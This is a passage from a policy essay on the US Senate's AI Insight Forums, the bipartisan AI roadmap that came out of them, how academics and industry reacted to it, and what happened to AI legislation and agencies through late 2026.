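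The same caution applies to claims that business shaped the roadmap. Casado had warned of "misguided regulations that could stifle innovation", and the hosts repeatedly added that rules should leave room for innovation or protect companies' proprietary information. But Schumer had called innovation his "North Star" six months before Casado spoke, so the hosts may not have taken this emphasis from investors. The hosts invited many more business guests than professors, so business probably had more influence, but the text of the roadmap is not enough to confirm this.

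### What would count as evidence of influence

Leach's study shows how much more a researcher can do with a public record. Leach analysed six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings had 21 witnesses, and the recordings run to 15 hours. Leach examined who testified, how they described AI's effects and how they used those descriptions to argue for or against particular rules. Bengio and Russell testified at one of the hearings.

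Leach also cites a longer example from a book by Waldman. At more than fifteen hearings of another Senate committee between 2015 and 2020, technology executives described privacy as users' choice and control. Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission's guidance often deferred to industry best practices. Repetition over several years, followed by similar language in official documents, is stronger evidence of influence than a single resemblance, but it does not establish who persuaded whom.

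Nothing like this is possible for the forums. Senator Chuck Schumer's office posted statements, and the hosts released no transcript or drafts. Three kinds of evidence would help most:

- **Dated drafts** could show that a passage appeared or changed soon after a researcher spoke.
- **A senator or aide** could say that a particular researcher had changed their mind, ideally with notes from the time.
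- **An unusual detail** could appear in the roadmap after only one researcher had proposed it.

There are no public examples of the first. The roadmap doesn't provide the second, since the hosts thanked their guests as a group and credited no recommendation to a named person. For the third, the best candidate is the passage on displacement by general-purpose AI. Korinek had warned of this in detail at a forum where several other guests played down the danger. But the roadmap included none of the details that were his own, such as the commission or the "seed" payment, and unions and other AI researchers also feared that machines would replace workers.

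Titus has the clearest link to one of the senators who wrote the roadmap. After the eighth forum, Senator Young called for a way to measure levels of risk, which is close to what Titus had just proposed in writing. The call for standard baselines then appeared in the hosts' summary. However, Ng and Mądry had also asked for better measurement, so Young could have taken the idea from them.

Even if Titus did persuade Young, it may not have happened at the forum. Titus and Young were both members of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, and the hosts told committees to consider that commission's recommendations on biological weapons. Bengio and Russell could also have reached senators outside the forums, because any senator's staff could read the prepared statements from July that the Senate Judiciary Committee had published.

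## From the roadmap to December 2026: reception and results

In December 2023, the four hosts expected to start legislating soon. By December 2026, Congress had still not passed a law requiring developers to prove a frontier model safe before release, although senators from both parties had spent part of that year negotiating a safety bill.

Shortly before the seventh forum, Senator Young told an audience that he was "frankly a little surprised" by how little disagreement there was about government's role, according to Lazzaro. When the last forum ended, Senator Rounds told reporters that the group was considering "five or six" bills, Axios reported. He would not name them because he thought committees would be slower to accept bills that the hosts had already claimed. Schumer said that drafting had begun.

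### What the forums' academics thought of the roadmap

The roadmap came out five months later, and Max Tegmark was one of the academics who received it more warmly. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, Tegmark (2024) applauded the four senators and welcomed their recognition of the risks from AGI. He also said the country urgently needed regulation, but did not mention that the senators had left out his licensing plan.

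Suresh Venkatasubramanian was much harsher. He joked on X that the hosts had written the roadmap like students who needed a passing grade, and wondered if they had used ChatGPT. In the fuller response that Miller and Hendrix published, he said his overwhelming feeling was "disappointment and sadness". He thought the forums, although skewed, could have led to both research money and protections for the public. He also complained that the hosts had ignored the executive branch's earlier work, including the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which he and Alondra Nelson had worked on.

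Nelson similarly wrote that compromise had stripped the roadmap of protections for rights before the legislative process had begun. Fortune (2024) quoted her as calling the roadmap "too flimsy to protect our values".

All three wanted binding rules, so their reactions to the roadmap probably differed because they compared it with different things. Congress had done very little about AGI, and Tegmark saw even a request to study it as progress. On discrimination and accountability, the White House had already published principles and an executive order, and the senators added little to them.

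Academics who had not spoken at the forums disagreed about the details. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Frazier (*The Road to Regulating AI*, 2024) that she was pleased the hosts wanted to regulate what a system can do instead of relying on proxies such as computing power, which Yoshua Bengio had recommended as a rough guide. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University thought the hosts had taken the risk of catastrophe too seriously. He objected to classifying powerful models like nuclear secrets and described such provisions as a response to "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks".

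### A shadow report and a welcome from industry

On 20 May 2024, a coalition of civil society groups including Accountable Tech and AI Now published an alternative to the roadmap, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, one of the groups, said that it and 52 other organisations and advocates backed the document (EPIC, 2024). The coalition argued that senators had not needed a year of private meetings, because the evidence for regulation already existed. It listed 206 sources under 11 headings, from racial justice to climate change. Its demand that developers properly validate and test their systems is close to what Arvind Narayanan had asked for.

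The signatories included several professors, such as the linguist Emily Bender, but none of the 20 university researchers who had spoken at the forums. The coalition did quote Deborah Raji, who had said of US AI legislation that "there's nothing that's been passed".

The coalition also wrote that 41% of forum participants had ties to the technology industry. It took the figure from Miller's running account, which gives the same share for the first six forums, so the figure may leave out the last three. The coalition declined to analyse the roadmap in depth, calling this "futile", so its report is more useful for identifying what the hosts left out than for assessing the roadmap's content.

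Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who ran AI Now, called the nine forums "a stalling tactic". They wanted rules that "put the onus on companies to demonstrate products are safe" before release. Bengio and Stuart Russell had asked for much the same because they feared a loss of control, whereas Kak and West worried mainly about market power and harm to vulnerable people. *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024), from the Center for AI Policy, a group that works on catastrophic risk, was just as critical.

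Companies were much happier with the roadmap. IBM's chief executive, who had attended the first forum, said he would help implement it. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, praised the hosts for not calling for a single federal agency to regulate AI. Tegmark had asked for something close to such an agency, at least for general-purpose AI. Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) quoted the head of BSA, a software trade group, welcoming the focus on innovation. BSA also welcomed the call for a privacy law, so some of the industry's praise was for proposed rules.

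### Schumer's defence

Schumer answered that the roadmap was never meant to be a bill. "It's the committees that do the legislating," he said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*. He hoped Congress would pass some laws by the end of 2024, starting with whichever were ready first. He also planned to meet Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, because any law would also have to pass the House.

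This matched what Schumer had promised the committees in 2023. But the coalition pointed out that, as majority leader, he also had much influence over which bills reached the Senate floor. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who had spoken at the second forum, thought the real test was whether the four hosts would now help pass the guardrails.

Rumman Chowdhury, who attended the first forum, told Roll Call that the group was unlikely to have advanced specific legislation in an election year. The law firm Steptoe predicted that Congress would keep major AI provisions out of its must-pass bills, because one controversial clause could sink a whole package. It thought the next Congress might do better, depending on who won the election.

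### Bills that had a text but did not pass

The roadmap's most specific recommendations made some progress. In July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the CREATE AI Act, which would set up shared research computers, and the Future of AI Innovation Act, which covered AI standards and testing. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. House members reintroduced the CREATE AI Act later that year.

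University researchers got a smaller version of the shared computers. The National Science Foundation had started a pilot in January 2024, and technology companies donated some of the computing power. The pilot helped researchers who could not afford their own computing power, but it left them partly dependent on the companies.

Congress did not pass the extra money in 2024 either. Schumer had called for a "$32 billion surge in emergency funding" and told reporters a similar amount could go to defence. The Hill described the target for non-defence spending as $32 billion by 2026, the same target year the federal AI commission had chosen in 2021.

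Several of the forums' academics supported a privacy law, as did the hosts. The leading bill stalled in June 2024, when a House committee cancelled a vote on it.

Three bills on AI and elections got further. The Senate Rules Committee approved them on the day the hosts released the roadmap, with Schumer's strong support. That July, Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, tried to pass two of them by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop, but a Republican objected. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations on AI bills, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026).

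Narrower bills could still succeed. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including those made with AI. The hosts had recommended work on this problem. The law deals with a harm few people would defend and does not restrict how companies develop models.

### The AI Safety Institute changes its name

The AI Safety Institute was the closest thing the government had to the independent testing that Bengio and others wanted. The Biden administration created it in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test major new models before release. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute could not stop a company from releasing a model.

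In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the institute's work moved towards national security and competition. The centre still tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the department also wanted it to evaluate foreign AI systems and to resist foreign rules that the department considered burdensome to American companies.

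The roadmap may have made the institute easier to redirect. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group asked for money for it but did not ask Congress to give it a legal mandate, which would have made redirecting it harder. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have established the institute in law, but the group cited the bill only for its prize competitions. Still, the group could not have known who would run the Commerce Department in 2025, and Congress did not pass the bill.

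### A new president and a new majority

In November 2024 Donald Trump won the presidency and the Republicans won the Senate. Schumer became minority leader in January 2025, so he no longer controlled the Senate's agenda. Two of the other hosts, Rounds and Young, were now in the majority, but neither led the party or the Commerce Committee, which had the most responsibility for AI. Ted Cruz of Texas became the committee's chair.

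Trump revoked the October 2023 executive order on his first day in office, ending the duty to report very large training runs and safety test results to the government. The hosts had left committees to decide whether anything like the order's compute threshold belonged in law. They recommended no threshold of their own, so the order's threshold depended entirely on the president, who could revoke it without the votes in both chambers of Congress needed to repeal a law.

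### The fight over state laws

With no federal law, states began to write their own. In September 2025 California required developers of the largest models, defined by the same compute threshold as Biden's order, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law was much weaker than what Bengio and Russell wanted, since developers did not have to convince anyone that a model was safe, but it gave the threshold legal force that it no longer had at the federal level.

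Technology companies complained that they would have to follow many different sets of rules, and some members of Congress tried to bar state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on such laws but no federal rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Later drafts offered such federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a plan by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, to override state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. For someone who agrees with Bengio, the exchange is worthwhile only if the federal rules are stricter than the state ones, or likely to become so within the three years.

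### Testing and AGI return to Congress

The hosts had asked committees to work out when the law should require testing before release. Josh Hawley, who had refused to attend the first forum, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill on this in September 2025. It would bar developers from releasing the most advanced systems without taking part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Both senators had questioned Bengio and Russell at the public hearing in July 2023.

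The roadmap's request for an assessment of AGI had a more modest result. The annual defence law that Congress passed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to form a committee on the future of advanced AI, including AGI. Giving this task to the Pentagon fits the roadmap, which discussed AGI in its national security chapter. But a committee of defence officials will probably pay more attention to rival countries than to whether American companies can control their own models.

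By September 2026, bipartisan talks in the Senate had produced a draft bill much closer to what the researchers wanted. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws.

A power to block models would have gone well beyond the voluntary testing the hosts had encouraged. It might still fall short of Russell's rule, because a company with unclear test results could release its model unless the law put the burden of proof on the company rather than officials.

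*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators disagreed about how far to go, although their bill remained the most likely route to a law that year. By the end of September, the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz, who was negotiating with Klobuchar, as saying "we don’t yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". He said any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

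At about the same time, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). Two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed.

Bengio's off-switch, which the four hosts had not asked any committee to study, also found an unexpected supporter. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he favoured a "kill switch" for AI models that "go rogue".

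### After the midterms

The Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and AI became an issue in the contest to lead them in the Senate. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland ran against Schumer and told reporters that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI (Popli 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). His plan would require independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Tegmark had asked for both in 2023.

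John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). In the letter, he asked for policies to support outside evaluation of AI and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without people directing the work.

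Hickenlooper expected the Democrats to have as many as 56 seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so they would still need at least four Republicans, compared with the nine Schumer needed in 2024 with a majority of 51. President Trump could also veto whatever they passed. Van Hollen wants to change Senate procedures so that powerful companies cannot hold up a bill indefinitely.

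### Would the Senate hold such forums again?

The forums' hosts had argued that AI did not fit under any one committee. Hickenlooper now proposes to solve that problem with a select committee on AI that would work alongside the existing ones, and Van Hollen wants a joint committee of both chambers. Either committee could hold public hearings and draft laws for years, whereas the forums ended after three months. Senate Democrats were still debating how to set rules quickly on 20 November, when the Associated Press published *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

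In September 2026, Schumer again asked for a closed meeting, this time a classified briefing for all senators rather than a forum. It would cover how the administration was testing powerful models, limiting technology transfers to China and preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks (*Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026)). He wanted senior officials to explain their own actions, so secrecy is easier to justify than it was for a debate among outside experts. The request also suggests that senators knew little about the government's tests.

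Hickok and Rotenberg think holding the forums behind closed doors contributed to the failure of AI bills in 2024, because neither the public nor the press understood much about the proposals or the need to act. They belong to the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had objected to Schumer's private briefings in June 2023, so they are defending a position they took before the forums began.

Their explanation seems incomplete. Senate committees held public hearings on AI throughout 2023, and a committee voted publicly on the three election bills, but those bills failed too. By June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021, yet the Senate talks collapsed a few months later. Public attention may have mattered more at the election. In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But that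 question combined the two subjects, so some of those voters may have been thinking mainly of their electricity bills.

A fairer test of the forums may be whether they taught senators anything. In 2024, Chris Lewis of the advocacy group Public Knowledge hoped they had, and thought this could prevent mistakes in later laws. Mike Capps, who spoke at the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that the senators were well informed and that around 80 staff members were taking notes. He credited the closed format, because nobody was trying to get a partisan moment on television.

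Schumer said that more than 70 senators had attended at least one forum. He had counted more than 60 at the first, so the other eight forums probably added only about ten more. Far more senators therefore heard Musk and Altman than heard Bengio and Russell.

### How much was the roadmap's fault?

The hosts bear little responsibility when Congress did not pass a bill they had named and endorsed. They bear more when they asked a committee to "explore" or "consider" something and nobody had to produce a result. The table applies this distinction to the recommendations that match researchers' proposals.

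| Recommendation | What followed | Did the roadmap's weakness matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared research computers | A committee approved the bill, but it lapsed in January 2025 | Little, because the hosts named the bill |
| $32 billion a year | Congress passed no emergency funding in 2024 | Little, because the hosts gave an amount and a source for it |
| Privacy law | The leading bill stalled in the House in 2024 | Little, because the hosts clearly supported such a law |
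| Money for the AI Safety Institute | A new administration changed its name and purpose | Somewhat, because the hosts did not ask for a legal mandate |
| Testing before release | Senators negotiated a bill in 2026 but did not agree on it | Probably a good deal in 2024, but much less by 2026 |
| Assessment of AGI | Congress ordered a Pentagon committee in 2025 | Somewhat, because the hosts gave no committee the task and set no deadline |

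A stronger roadmap would not necessarily have produced stronger laws. Republicans could block a bill in the Senate and controlled the House, and Rounds and Young might not have signed a document that called for licences. The roadmap's wording was probably not the only obstacle, since the senators in the 2026 talks had a specific draft and still could not agree.

But the hosts could have made better use of their time. Schumer controlled the Senate floor for more than seven months after the roadmap came out. If the hosts had published a draft law on pre-release AI testing, senators would have had to say what they disliked about it, and the negotiators in 2026 could have started from those objections.
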